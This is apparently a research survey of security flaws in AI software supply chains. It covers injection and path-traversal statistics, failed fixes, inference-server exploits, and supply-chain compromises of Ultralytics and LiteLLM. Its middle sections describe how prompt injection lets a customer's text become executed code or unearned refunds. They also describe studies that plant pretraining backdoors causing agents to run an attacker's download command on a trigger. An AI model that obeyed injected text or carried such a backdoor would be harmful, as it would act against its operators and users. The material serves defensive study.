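| Injection of commands, code, database queries or web scripts | 133 | 25.1% |
| Path traversal | 130 | 24.6% |
| Weak control over who may do what | 76 | 14.4% |
| Outsiders choose which address or file the program uses | 45 | 8.5% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 27 | 5.1% |
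| Resource exhaustion | 18 | 3.4% |
| Errors in calculation or in handling exceptions | 14 | 2.6% |
| Reading outside the allotted memory | 6 | 1.1% |
| Other | 80 | 15.1% |

Server-side request forgery accounts for 25 of the 45 flaws in the fourth row. Wang and colleagues combine several of these rows into one category, "improper control of a resource through its lifetime", and report that it contains 242 flaws, or 45.7%, although the individual labels in their table add up to 226. They attribute the category's size to the difficulty of managing memory, files and network connections in language-model workloads. But more than half of the category is path traversal, which can make a program open the wrong file even when its workload is small. Their data therefore support the view that these are ordinary software flaws better than their explanation does.

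Injection flaws fit this view less clearly. In 28 of the 133 cases, the faulty program trusted text that a model had written. These include the LlamaIndex flaw and one in LangChain that let a user get the model to write harmful database queries. A defender of the view would point out that the last step is the same as in any other injection. They would add that the usual rule against running text from an untrusted source still applies, though it is harder to follow when the product is meant to run what the model writes.

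### Whether the usual repairs work

In the first version of the paper, 300 of the 529 flaws (56.7%) had a fix available, and 24 of those fixes (8%) didn't work. The failed fixes led to 34 further flaws, which are included in the 529. The true failure rate is probably higher, since a failed fix is counted only if somebody notices and reports the problem.

Path traversal and injection make up 42 of the 58 flaws in this group. One attempted repair failed in MLflow, a widely used tool for tracking machine-learning experiments. The tool checked file paths for suspicious parts such as the two dots, but web addresses can also represent a dot by a code. An attacker who used the code could get past the check and delete files on the server. The maintainers changed the check, but it still decoded addresses more than once and mishandled characters such as tabs, so an attacker could get past it again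 by breaking up the code with a tab.

Similarly, LlamaIndex's maintainers tried to make code written by the model safe by rejecting any that contained underscores, which many attacks need. Somebody then found an attack that worked without them.

Both projects tried to recognise bad input, which requires the programmer to anticipate every form it can take. A well-known alternative for file paths is to convert the path to its final form and accept it only if it lies in a permitted folder. The MLflow case supports the view that known remedies, properly applied, are what AI projects need. LlamaIndex had no equally simple option. It could have run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions, but this would limit the damage from bad code, not identify it.

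Someone also has to apply the remedy. Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Poster*, a preliminary study of 6,427 reports on huntr, found that maintainers had fixed only 50.5% of the AI flaws with a severity rating, compared with 99.7% of the flaws in other open-source software. They infer that AI flaws are harder to fix, which would count against the view that these are ordinary software flaws. However, the reports on other software date from 2021 to 2023, while those on AI software run from late 2023 to February 2025, so maintainers of AI projects had less time to fix the flaws. AI projects may also have fewer people to fix them. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

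Wang and colleagues added a scan of the public internet in the revised paper. They found services by searching for identifying text, such as the page title "RAGFlow", and read each service's version number from its pages. Of 63,243 services, 28,870 (45.6%) ran a version with a known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. The share varied widely between programs. It was 84% for RAGFlow, which answers questions from a company's documents, 9% for Gradio, a toolkit for building web pages around models, and zero for TensorBoard, which displays the progress of training.

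A version number doesn't prove that an attack would succeed. The owner may have turned off the faulty feature, or fixed it without changing the number. The scan also covers only services that anyone on the internet can reach, and their owners may be less careful than most. Even so, nearly half is a large share, and an attacker needs only published information to find these services.

### Why AI projects repeat known mistakes

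AI projects still need these old remedies partly because much of their software began as research. Someone who writes a program to test an idea usually runs it on machines that only their own group can use, so they have little reason to add user accounts or to distrust messages from their own computers. For example, PyTorch's system for training on several machines let the machines exchange Python objects in pickle form without adequate checks. Anyone who could send one of those messages could run code on the main machine. This may be tolerable in a locked laboratory, but it is dangerous once a company runs the same program on a shared network.

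Software released for public use often keeps default settings that assume a laboratory environment. Wang and colleagues note that many frameworks rely on users to deploy them in a secure local environment, but that many users put them on open networks without access controls. By default, TorchServe would fetch a model from any web address. The ComfyUI users who unknowingly exposed their machines made a related mistake. Open defaults help a new user get a program working in a few minutes, so maintainers who compete for users have some incentive to keep them.

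Developers also copy each other's code, along with any flaws in it. Oligo Security, which sells security software, traced one unsafe pattern through several inference servers and named it ShadowMQ. The servers use ZeroMQ, a library that passes messages between programs. Its Python version has a convenient function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives a message and loads it with pickle, which runs any code hidden in the message. If the connection is open to the network and requires no password, a stranger can use this to run code on the server.

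Oligo first noticed the pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Oligo's researchers had then found code nearly identical to Llama Stack's original code in vLLM, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. The affected file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

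The projects fixed the flaw in different ways. vLLM switched users to a newer engine without it, Nvidia made the server verify that messages came from a trusted sender, and Modular adopted a safer message format. According to Oligo, SGLang's fixes were incomplete, and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable. These fixes were all standard, but five or six teams had to discover that they needed them.

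The evidence for copying is strongest for SGLang and Modular. Llama Stack and vLLM may have chosen the same convenient function independently, since the function's documentation gave little warning of the danger. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, but many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and Oligo could link only some of them to inference servers.

Engines can also fail in similar ways without sharing code. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, sorted 929 bugs from five engines by symptom and cause. The patterns were similar across engines, with correlations above 0.5. Most of these bugs have nothing to do with security, but the similarity suggests that a flaw in one inference engine is a reason to check the others, whether or not they share code.

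### Inference servers in 2026

A flaw in LMDeploy, an inference server, shows how an old mistake can appear in a new feature. Its `load_image()` function, used with language models that accept images, fetched an image from whatever address a request contained. It didn't check whether the address led to a machine inside the operator's network, so it was open to server-side request forgery. The maintainers added the check in version 0.12.3.

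An attacker exploited the flaw on a decoy server run by the security company Sysdig on 22 April 2026, 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub published its advisory (Chizhik, 2026, *LMDeploy CVE-2026-33626*). In less than eight minutes, the attacker used the picture function to probe the cloud provider's internal information service, a Redis data store and the port of a MySQL database. Obscurity did not protect LMDeploy, which had only 7,798 GitHub stars, far fewer than vLLM or Ollama. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Sysdig as saying that over six months it had repeatedly seen attacks on AI infrastructure come this quickly. One decoy can't show how many real servers were affected, but the attacker evidently thought a familiar web flaw in a fairly small AI project was worth exploiting.

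Other results from 2026 fit the ordinary view less well. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fuzzed vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. Most fuzzers send malformed data, but theirs, GRIEF, sends valid requests and varies their timing so that they overlap, compete for memory or stop halfway. The researchers claim 15 potential vulnerabilities, although their table lists 13. Maintainers have confirmed ten, and two have CVEs.

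Seven of the findings concern requests that interfere with each other's data. An inference server stores intermediate results in a key-value cache to avoid processing the same text twice. One bug let the server use stale results left by a different request. The researchers tested the effect on school arithmetic problems, including one about how many baby outfits a woman had. The model correctly answered 87 when the request ran alone, but answered 63 in all ten trials when a hostile request ran at the same time. The wrong answer was fluent, and the server reported no error. An attacker could use this method to corrupt a stranger's answer but had little control over the result, since three unrelated hostile prompts produced exactly the same wrong text.

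Another bug allowed a single client to almost stop the service for everyone else. Normally, other users waited a median of 12.1 milliseconds for the first piece of an answer. Then the hostile client began sending the same valid request repeatedly, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 requests from other users received any output, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. In a separate test, GRIEF took about two minutes to find a combination of valid requests that crashed SGLang.

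Programmers have long dealt with stale caches and unfair scheduling in databases and operating systems, so these are in a sense known mistakes too. But the usual advice to reject bad input doesn't help when every request is valid. Maintainers have to find out how the server's own parts interact, and few existing tests cover that. Liu and colleagues had already found that more than 35% of inference-engine bugs had symptoms other than a crash, such as a wrong answer or a slow response. Zhao and colleagues ran their tests on their own servers, mostly with a very small model. The danger to a commercial service would depend on how it separates its customers and limits their requests.

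Fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on altered inputs, doesn't always find flaws. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports fuzzing the code that reads GGUF, a single-file format for models that people run on their own computers. In 24 hours, the code ran more than 12 million times on altered files with no memory error detected, and no malformed file got past the initial checks. The paper includes the caveat that other files might still cause a failure, but the result is evidence against the idea that all AI software has poor basic checks.

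### Whether the counts follow the bounties

The main weakness in the case for the ordinary view is that 348 of the 529 flaws in *SoK* (66%) came from huntr, a bug bounty platform. After the security company Protect AI acquired huntr in 2023, the platform concentrated on AI projects and, as Ayala and Garcia describe, offered higher bounties for them than it had for other software. The counts may therefore reflect where bounty hunters had a reason to look.

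Payment can affect which kinds of flaw hunters report, as well as which projects they choose. A hunter has to demonstrate the problem to somebody who will check it. She can demonstrate path traversal by retrieving one file she should not be able to see. Subtle manipulation of a training dataset is much harder to demonstrate, and the maintainers of a chat interface could do little about it anyway. A hunter who has learned to find path traversal in one project can try the same method on the next ten. The study's flaws are concentrated in a few projects, with AnythingLLM, MLflow, Lunary and PaddlePaddle together accounting for 178, or a third of the total.

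The published totals don't show how many of the 98 flaws that the researchers judged specific to language models came from sources other than huntr. The number could be anywhere from zero to all 98, which would be 54% of the 181 flaws from those sources. Either extreme is very unlikely, but 81.5% is not a reliable estimate of the share of AI flaws in general that are ordinary.

The official databases are not a fully independent check either. When the same flaw appeared in several sources, Wang and colleagues kept the huntr copy and removed the others, which makes huntr look more dominant than if they had counted every source in which a flaw appeared. But the overlap also suggests that many CVEs and advisories for AI projects began as bounty reports, so the official counts have some of the same bias. The five most common weaknesses in Ayala and Garcia's data, led by path traversal and improper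 access control, are all ordinary, but that data also comes from huntr and so adds little independent evidence.

The best reply to the objection is evidence that didn't come from bug bounties. Nguyen and colleagues' sample of developer discussions probably overstates the share of model problems, but it still contained several times as many ordinary software problems, even excluding the disputed crashes. The attacker who targeted LMDeploy wasn't seeking a bounty either, and chose a well-known type of web flaw.

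The use made of the counts also matters. A bounty may explain why somebody found a flaw in MLflow, but the flaw already existed, and the maintainers need to repair it whatever share of the total it represents. The objection weakens this practical advice much less than it weakens the percentage. It is a stronger objection to any claim that the remaining problems are few or minor. GRIEF looked for combinations of good requests that cause failures, rather than for a single bad request, and within a few hours of testing found failures that a bounty hunter who sends one request at a time would be unlikely to see.

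## The view that models, prompts and data bring new weaknesses

Nearly all the flaws described so far are in code that a maintainer can find and repair. People who think AI brings its own weaknesses accept this, but they argue that records built around faulty code and version numbers leave out part of the risk. The records don't show how an attacker's words can pass through a model and reach the faulty code. They also can't include a weakness that comes from a model's training data, where no code is at fault. If this is right, a team could install every published fix and still run a chatbot that strangers can use against the team.

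### What 295 advisories record

The study by Shifat and colleagues of 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 offers evidence for and against this view. Of these advisories, 226 affect packages whose main purpose is to run or direct language models, and 34 affect supporting software, such as databases for document search. The other 35 affect packages that have little to do with language models. About two-thirds of the advisories are rated critical or high severity.

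Between them the advisories carry 99 different CWE labels. The ten most frequent are all familiar.

| CWE label | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 24 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | 22 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 22 |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting, or planting scripts in web pages (CWE-79) | 19 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 18 |
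| Text matching that can take extremely long (CWE-1333) | 14 |
| Allocating resources without limits (CWE-770) | 12 |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) | 11 |
| Database query injection (CWE-89) | 11 |

Shifat and colleagues conclude that language-model software shows no new class of code weakness. This conclusion follows partly from their method, because advisory writers choose labels from the existing CWE list, and counting those labels can't reveal a weakness that isn't on the list. The researchers also read 100 advisories closely and found no new kind of code flaw, which is better evidence than the count.

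They drew those 100 at random from the 260 advisories that had some connection to language models. Two of the researchers independently labelled each advisory using the OWASP list of risks, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.76. An advisory could have more than one label.

| OWASP category | Advisories | Most frequent CWE label in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 | Operating-system command injection (9) |
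| Excessive agency | 20 | Command injection (8) |
| Prompt injection | 18 | Command injection (5) |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 | None above 3 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 | Allocating resources without limits (5) |
| Improper output handling | 12 | Command injection (4) |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 | Unsafe deserialization (4) |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 | None above 3 |

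No advisory in the sample concerned system prompt leakage or misinformation. Shifat and colleagues suggest that these risks may exist but go unreported.

More than a third of the advisories (37) had several labels. Ten of the 18 prompt injection cases also involved improper output handling, ten involved excessive agency, and seven involved both. In these seven, an attacker's text influenced the model, the program failed to check the model's output, and the output reached something that could act on it. The CWE label describes only the last of these steps.

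### Whether "supply chain" is too broad a label

The 44% for supply chain is less informative than it appears because it depends on how broadly OWASP's definition is read. If "compromised" means tampered with, few advisories would qualify, since most describe unintentional mistakes. A looser reading covers almost everything in the database, because someone depends on every package there. The researchers evidently read it loosely, since one of their examples is the template flaw in spacy-llm, an ordinary mistake in a legitimate package.

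The "supply chain" label also gives a maintainer little idea of what went wrong or what to check. Its 44 advisories span 37 of the 55 CWE labels in the whole sample, and the most frequent CWE appears only nine times. The "excessive agency" label is more informative, since 8 of its 20 advisories involve command injection.

The sample does contain a more useful figure. Prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency all concern what goes into a model, what comes out, or what the model has permission to do. Adding their totals counts some advisories more than once, so the overlaps have to come off, and the seven advisories with all three labels have to go back on:

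18 + 12 + 20 − 10 − 10 − 8 + 7 = 29

In 29 of the 100 advisories, the researchers judged that a model was part of the problem in one of these ways. The share among all 260 could be several points higher or lower, but it would still be a substantial minority. Advisories have no field that identifies these cases.

### How a customer's message can become running code

Suppose the bicycle shop's program emails each customer a summary of their chat. The model writes the summary, and the program puts it into an email template, a text with marked gaps that a template engine fills in. Besides inserting names and dates, many engines evaluate short expressions inside the markers. If the programmer hasn't confined the engine properly, an expression can access the rest of the program.

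A customer asks the model to include a certain piece of text in the summary, and that text contains an expression inside the template engine's own markers. The program joins her message to the shop's instructions and sends both to the model as one stretch of text. The model can't reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the text it should only summarize, so it may do as she asks, which is called prompt injection. The program then pastes the finished summary into the template before running the template engine. The engine can't distinguish the customer's markers from the shop's, so it also evaluates her expression, with all the permissions the program has.

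The attacker can also be someone other than the person chatting. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) use the term indirect prompt injection for instructions hidden in a web page, email or document that a program later passes to the model. If the shop's chatbot reads product descriptions from a supplier's website, somebody who can edit that website can put the same text there for the chatbot to read when an innocent customer asks a question.

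An advisory for this flaw would list the package, the affected versions and the severity, and classify it as CWE-94, code injection. These details would be correct and would be enough for the maintainer to repair the template, so that the program passes the summary to the engine as a plain value and the engine never looks for markers in it. But the structured fields would not show that the text came through a model, that a supplier's website could start the attack, or what the program had permission to do. A reader who sees only "code injection" may check the forms where customers type and overlook the model's output, because it looks like text the program itself produced.

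At least two of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues read describe a similar attack, through a tool instead of the template. Both concern software built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The attacker's prompt shapes the arguments that the model passes to a tool, and the tool puts them into a system command. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of their study of 529 flaws, reports 24 in which a program trusted a model's output, down from 28 in the first version. Eleven of the 24 led to injected code or commands, five to injected database queries, four to file tampering, three to scripts in web pages and one to a forged server request.

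The ordinary view is mostly right about how to fix these 24 flaws, because following the old rule against running untrusted text would protect both the template and the system command.

That rule works less well for excessive agency. Suppose the shop has repaired its template and lets the chatbot issue refunds of up to £50. A customer may now be able to get refunds she isn't owed by sending a message that steers the model. Every function works as its author intended, so there is no faulty code to correct and no fixed version to install. The shop has to decide which actions the model may take without a person's approval, and it can't get that answer from an advisory. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. A single severity score for a library therefore can't describe the risk in both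 cases.

Security engineers have seen similar problems in older software, where an outsider could get a trusted program to use its authority on their behalf. Engineers could usually list the requests that would cause trouble in those programs, but nobody can list all the sentences that might cause it in a language model.

### When private data or planted data is the problem

Seventeen of the 100 advisories involved the disclosure of sensitive information, but the same leak can have different causes. The shop's chatbot might tell one customer another customer's address because its search tool doesn't check whose order it is fetching, because it keeps notes from all conversations in one shared memory, or because the model was fine-tuned on old emails and memorized the address. A user who sees the address can't tell which of these happened. The search tool has an ordinary access control flaw,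 which a CVE could easily describe. In the memorization case no code is faulty, and the shop may have to retrain the model without the emails. As Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note, a defence against memorization doesn't stop a search tool from returning too much, so an investigator has to know where the data was stored before choosing a remedy.

"Poisoning", or planting data to change how a model behaves, is a similarly loose term. An attacker can plant text in a model's original training (pretraining) data, in its fine-tuning examples, or in the documents that a finished chatbot searches. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites PoisonedRAG, an attack on searched documents that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents for each target question. The chatbot's operator could undo that attack by deleting the five documents, but deleting a document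 doesn't remove its effect on a model that has already been trained on it.

Advisories rarely cover this last problem. Shifat and colleagues classified only seven advisories as poisoning, mostly for software that retrieves documents. The most frequent CWE label among them was unsafe deserialization, which describes software that mishandles the data it receives. None of the study's examples involves a model that learned something harmful from planted text.

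### How few documents an attacker needs

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested an assumption that many people held until recently, that large models are safer from poisoning because they learn from more data. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, say 0.1%, they would need more poisoned text as the training data grew.

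In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, so the largest of these received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on either half or double the usual amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

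The researchers compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger. They measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but they worked about equally well in both.

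The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data in several smaller tests. In one, the researchers continued training a model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data there from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success.

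Souly and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. Gibberish output is only a nuisance, and they chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Most importantly, they didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. They also left open whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents.

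### From gibberish to commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, and planted documents that linked a trigger to a command to download and run a program from an attacker's address. They then turned each model into an agent that works in a computer's terminal, using three further stages of training on clean data only.

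One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could appear on a target's machine without the attacker doing anything more. In the main experiment, 0.1% of the training data was poisoned.

| Model size | Attack success, file path | Attack success, rare characters |
|---|---|---|
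| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages come from a generous measure, which counts a success if the agent produces the command at least once in 32 runs of the same request. An agent that produces it in 1% of independent attempts would score 1 − 0.99³², or about 27%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

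The results depended heavily on the form of the planted text. Some documents imitated a conversation in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as a technical manual might. With the file path trigger and the largest model, the prose documents gave the 92.7% in the table, while the imitation conversations gave 3.2%. Ordinary prose is also harder to spot, which makes it harder to filter out of the data.

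The attack was much less effective when less of the training data was poisoned. A rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 poisoned documents, which an attacker would find hard to place. The researchers tested lower rates only with the rare characters, in single runs of the largest model. The attack succeeded 20.0% of the time in the comparable run at 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, which still meant 2,500 poisoned documents. They attributed the slight rise at the lowest rate to chance.

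The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ, but it suggests that planting a command takes considerably more poisoned data than causing gibberish. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many documents other attacks need. The newer experiment also shows that later training on clean data can't be relied on to remove a backdoor.

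An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely this is for comments posted on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text used for training. When they replaced existing comments with their own text in stored copies of the pages, 71.9% of the replacements survived the conversion to plain text. Only 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

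Graf and colleagues think automated posting makes this feasible. It may be harder than they suggest, because sites with comment sections may require an account or delete spam. They also found that adverts did not work, since the text that crawlers collect doesn't include them.

Their own training experiments were more reassuring. Planting comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, shifted the models' preferences. But after fine-tuning on clean conversations, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, by contrast, larger models were more vulnerable. One possible reason is that clean conversations can gradually change a general preference but rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the model's response to it. Neither study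 tested a model close in size to the leading commercial ones.

### Why developers don't report planted triggers

Developers report the problems they notice, and a backdoor shows very few signs. The poisoned agents in the study by Hu and colleagues never produced the command on a standard set of terminal tasks. They produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on versions of the test requests without the trigger. The largest poisoned models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. A developer who tested the poisoned agent in the usual way would find nothing wrong and have no reason to open an issue.

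A fall in overall quality is a poor warning sign too. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predict clean text when a share ε of their training data is corrupted. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

Here C and a are positive numbers that vary with the model and the length of its training. The damage shrinks as ε shrinks. The researchers used larger shares of poison than a typical backdoor needs because they were studying general damage. At a share of 0.00016%, the effect on overall quality would presumably be too small to detect.

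Even a careful test of the original model may miss a backdoor. *Large Language Model Supply Chain: Open Problems From the Security Perspective* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which attackers hid a backdoor that appeared only after somebody compressed the model. Researchers have developed tests for hidden triggers, but a developer who downloads a model is unlikely to run one without a reason to suspect a problem.

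In the sample of 753 discussions, Nguyen and colleagues found 29 data integrity issues, including the dataset with malicious web addresses, which a person can see by opening the file. The low count suggests that visible tampering with data is uncommon or that few people look for it, but it provides almost no evidence about triggers.

The same reasoning doesn't show that planted triggers are common, because none of these experiments found one in a model that the public was using. Researchers trained the models themselves and knew where the poison was. Souly and colleagues add that a defender can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to the poisoned documents. The best-supported conclusion is that the attack can work on small models and that existing reports can't show how often anyone has tried it.

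Some defences work without finding the trigger. A backdoored agent still has to issue its command, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, limiting the agent's permissions and asking a person to approve risky actions. These old measures work whether the bad command came from a planted document or a customer's message. They would help less if a model wrote subtle flaws into the code it produced. Hu and colleagues haven't shown that poisoning can cause this, and they list it as an open question.

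### How three different figures fit together

Shifat and colleagues found no new class of code weakness. Wang and colleagues judged 18.5% of the flaws they studied to be specific to language models. In the developer discussions, 15.8% of the issues (241 of 1,525) fell under models or data. These findings can all be right because each study classified its material by a different criterion. For example, a model file that runs code when somebody loads it could be classified differently under each one.

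| Study | Sorts by | Where the file belongs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifat and colleagues | Type of code flaw | Unsafe deserialization, an existing type | No new type |
| Wang and colleagues | Resource involved | Specific to language models, because the resource is a model file | 18.5% specific to language models |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Component affected | System and software, because the problem is in how the program loads the file | 15.8% under models and data |

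The choice greatly affects the percentages. Wang and colleagues count 28 flaws in loading model files as specific to language models, and without them that category's share would be 13.2%. Nguyen and colleagues count 85 reports of unsafe deserialization under software. If all of these involved model files and moved to the model category, the share for models and data would rise to 21.4%, which would reverse the order of the two studies.

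Of the 98 flaws that make up the 18.5%, only 24 depend on what a model writes, or 4.5% of all 529 flaws. Another 54 involve the handling of model files, prompt templates, datasets and similar resources. The other 20 are in systems for managing models or for training them on several machines. Wang and colleagues say that the flaws in the management systems stem from traditional kinds of attack. One is the missing access check in Lunary, which they count as specific to language models because the data at risk included prompts.

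That is far below the 29% of advisories in which Shifat and colleagues saw a problem with a model's input, output or permissions. The gap comes partly from the broader OWASP definitions and partly from a search that selected advisories mentioning language models. The advisories are also more recent, and developers have been giving models more tools to use. The share of flaws that involve a model's behaviour may therefore be rising, but establishing that would take a single study that uses the same definitions throughout.

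## The view that deliberate tampering is the larger danger

Almost all the weaknesses counted so far are accidents. An accidental flaw harms nobody until an attacker learns of it, finds a machine that has it and breaks in. Someone who hides a password stealer in a popular package can skip most of that work, because the victims install the code themselves, often automatically, and it runs with their permissions. People who think tampering is the larger danger add that it has already happened to widely used AI packages, whereas the planted triggers described above have turned up only in models that researchers had poisoned.

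Vulnerability records are a poor guide to the danger of deliberate tampering. CVE records leave out malicious packages and cover compromised ones only at a numbering authority's discretion, so studies built on such records, like that of Wang and colleagues, are unlikely to include a hijacked release. The usual advice for accidental flaws, to install each new release at once, can also increase the danger. People who follow it get repairs early, but they are also the first to receive a release that an attacker has altered.

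### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics publishes a Python package that recognises objects in pictures. Its GitHub project had more than 30,000 stars, according to the security company ReversingLabs, and many other AI packages depend on it.

The project used GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts in response to events, such as an outsider proposing a change to the code. Each proposal comes from a branch, a separate copy of the code whose name the outsider chooses. One of the scripts pasted that name into a system command, the same mistake as in the bicycle shop's photo program. An account called openimbot sent two proposals from branches with commands in their names, and the build machine ran the commands.

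The attacker's commands ran with permission to write to the project's build cache, where GitHub keeps files so that later builds needn't fetch or make them again (Nesbitt, 2026). The attacker left altered files there. When the maintainers' own script next built a release, it restored those files, produced a package containing a cryptocurrency miner and uploaded it to PyPI as version 8.3.41 on 4 December. The source code on GitHub never changed, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with it.

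Users discovered the attack because the package no longer matched its source. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* describes how a developer called "metrizable" compared the two and posted a warning on GitHub. In another thread, developers noted that Google Colab, an online service for running Python, had blocked systems running the Ultralytics software. But according to Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining*, the first report came from further down the supply chain, and was made to ComfyUI, an image-generation program that many people use with an add-on that needs Ultralytics. Some of these users had probably never heard of Ultralytics, so ComfyUI was a natural place to complain.

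ComfyUI's developers told users that the miner affected Mac and Linux machines but not Windows, probably because the attacker wanted servers. They changed the program's add-on manager to warn anyone with a bad version of Ultralytics and to hold the package at version 8.3.40. They thought most people who had only updated an add-on were safe, because an update usually didn't change the add-on's dependencies.

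On 5 December the maintainers released 8.3.42 as a safe replacement, but it contained the same miner. Glenn Jocher, the company's founder, then wrote that the malicious code seemed to enter during the publishing process. He stopped automatic releases, and a clean version, 8.3.43, came out the same day. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that malicious packages were available for more than 12 hours.

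About 36 hours later, according to Socket, another security company, the attacker published two more compromised versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. This time the attacker used an API token, a long-lived password for uploading packages, which the build scripts could still read. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) suggests that the token was left over from before the project adopted a newer way of publishing. Investigators could tell the two waves apart by their build attestations, signed records of where and how a package was built. The first wave had attestations because it came through the project's real build process, while the second had none, and no activity in the source code explained the new releases.

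The official entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), appeared on 10 December and lists no CVE. It marks 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 as affected, presumably because it covers everything from 8.3.41 until a fix in 8.3.47, but PyPI names only the other four versions. Its severity fields show no harm to availability, although a miner uses up the victim's computing power. A tool that relied on this entry would have warned people about the right package but also flagged two harmless releases.

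### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Machines that run it therefore often hold passwords for several paid services, which makes the library an attractive target.

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's automatic build ran as a safety check. TechInformed dates Trivy's compromise to 19 March. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three mistakes that made the attack possible: the build took whatever version of Trivy it was given, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases. By their account, the tampered scanner read the passwords, and the attackers used them to publish their own LiteLLM releases.

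LiteLLM version 1.82.7 reached PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) explains that the malware in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM, while 1.82.8 included a file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package was enough.

The malware collected login keys, cloud and database passwords, and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted them and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's but belonged to someone else. If it was running on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, it tried to copy every secret stored there and install a back door on each machine.

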